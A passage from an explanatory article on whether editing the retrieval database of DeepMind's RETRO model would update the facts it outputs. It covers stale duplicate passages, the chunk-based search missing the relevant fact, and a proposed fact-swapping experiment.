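| NVIDIA, RealToxicityPrompts | Wikipedia in place of the pretraining database | toxicity |

None of these tests involved editing a fact and checking whether RETRO gave the new version. Changing the database alone changed RETRO's perplexity and toxicity, so its output does depend on the database. But a better average over many tokens, or a change in tone, doesn't show that a new date or name in the database would replace an old one in the output. DeepMind's test on articles from September 2021 doesn't show this either, because the database was older than the articles.

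Updating RETRO's database would probably work only partly. The facts that change most visibly, such as who governs a large country, concern popular subjects, for which Qwen most often ignored the text it was given. Nothing in RETRO's training keeps such facts out of its weights. Adding new text also leaves the old text in place. A fact about a well-known subject may appear in thousands of documents among the database's 1.75 trillion tokens. Unless an editor found and corrected or removed them all, RETRO could still retrieve an outdated passage, like the one about the 2020 Paralympics that predated their postponement.

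### Why the search may find the topic and miss the fact

Even a fully corrected database helps only if the search returns the corrected passage. RETRO uses the last complete chunk of 64 tokens as its query, and that chunk often ends before the text turns to the fact the model needs. Suppose RETRO is writing about a city. One chunk describes the harbour, and halfway through the next the text turns to the mayor. The search used the harbour chunk as its query, so the passages it returned are probably about harbours. RETRO doesn't search again until it finishes the second chunk, and by then it has already written a mayor's name from its weights.

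RETRO's search adds to the problem because, unlike DPR, it was not trained to match questions with answers, and its averaged vectors retain little information about any one name or number. For the Room 404 question, a general explanation of the 404 error could easily be closer to the query than the sentence that names the laboratory.

For the same reason, a passage with an old version of a fact and one with the new version have almost the same vector, and the search has no information about which is more recent. RETRO normally retrieves two entries per chunk, so both could be outdated copies. The problem is worse if the edited fact is in the continuation. The search compares only the first 64 tokens of each entry, so the old and new entries can then have exactly the same key.

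Crespin and colleagues' method would be a good test of DeepMind's claim. Researchers could swap the facts about a few hundred subjects in every passage of a small database, keep the weights fixed, and ask RETRO the same questions before and after the change, recording which passages it retrieved. If RETRO retrieved the edited passage and still gave the old answer, the problem would be in its weights. If it didn't retrieve the edited passage, the problem would be in the search, and a retriever trained on questions might fix it without any change to the model.
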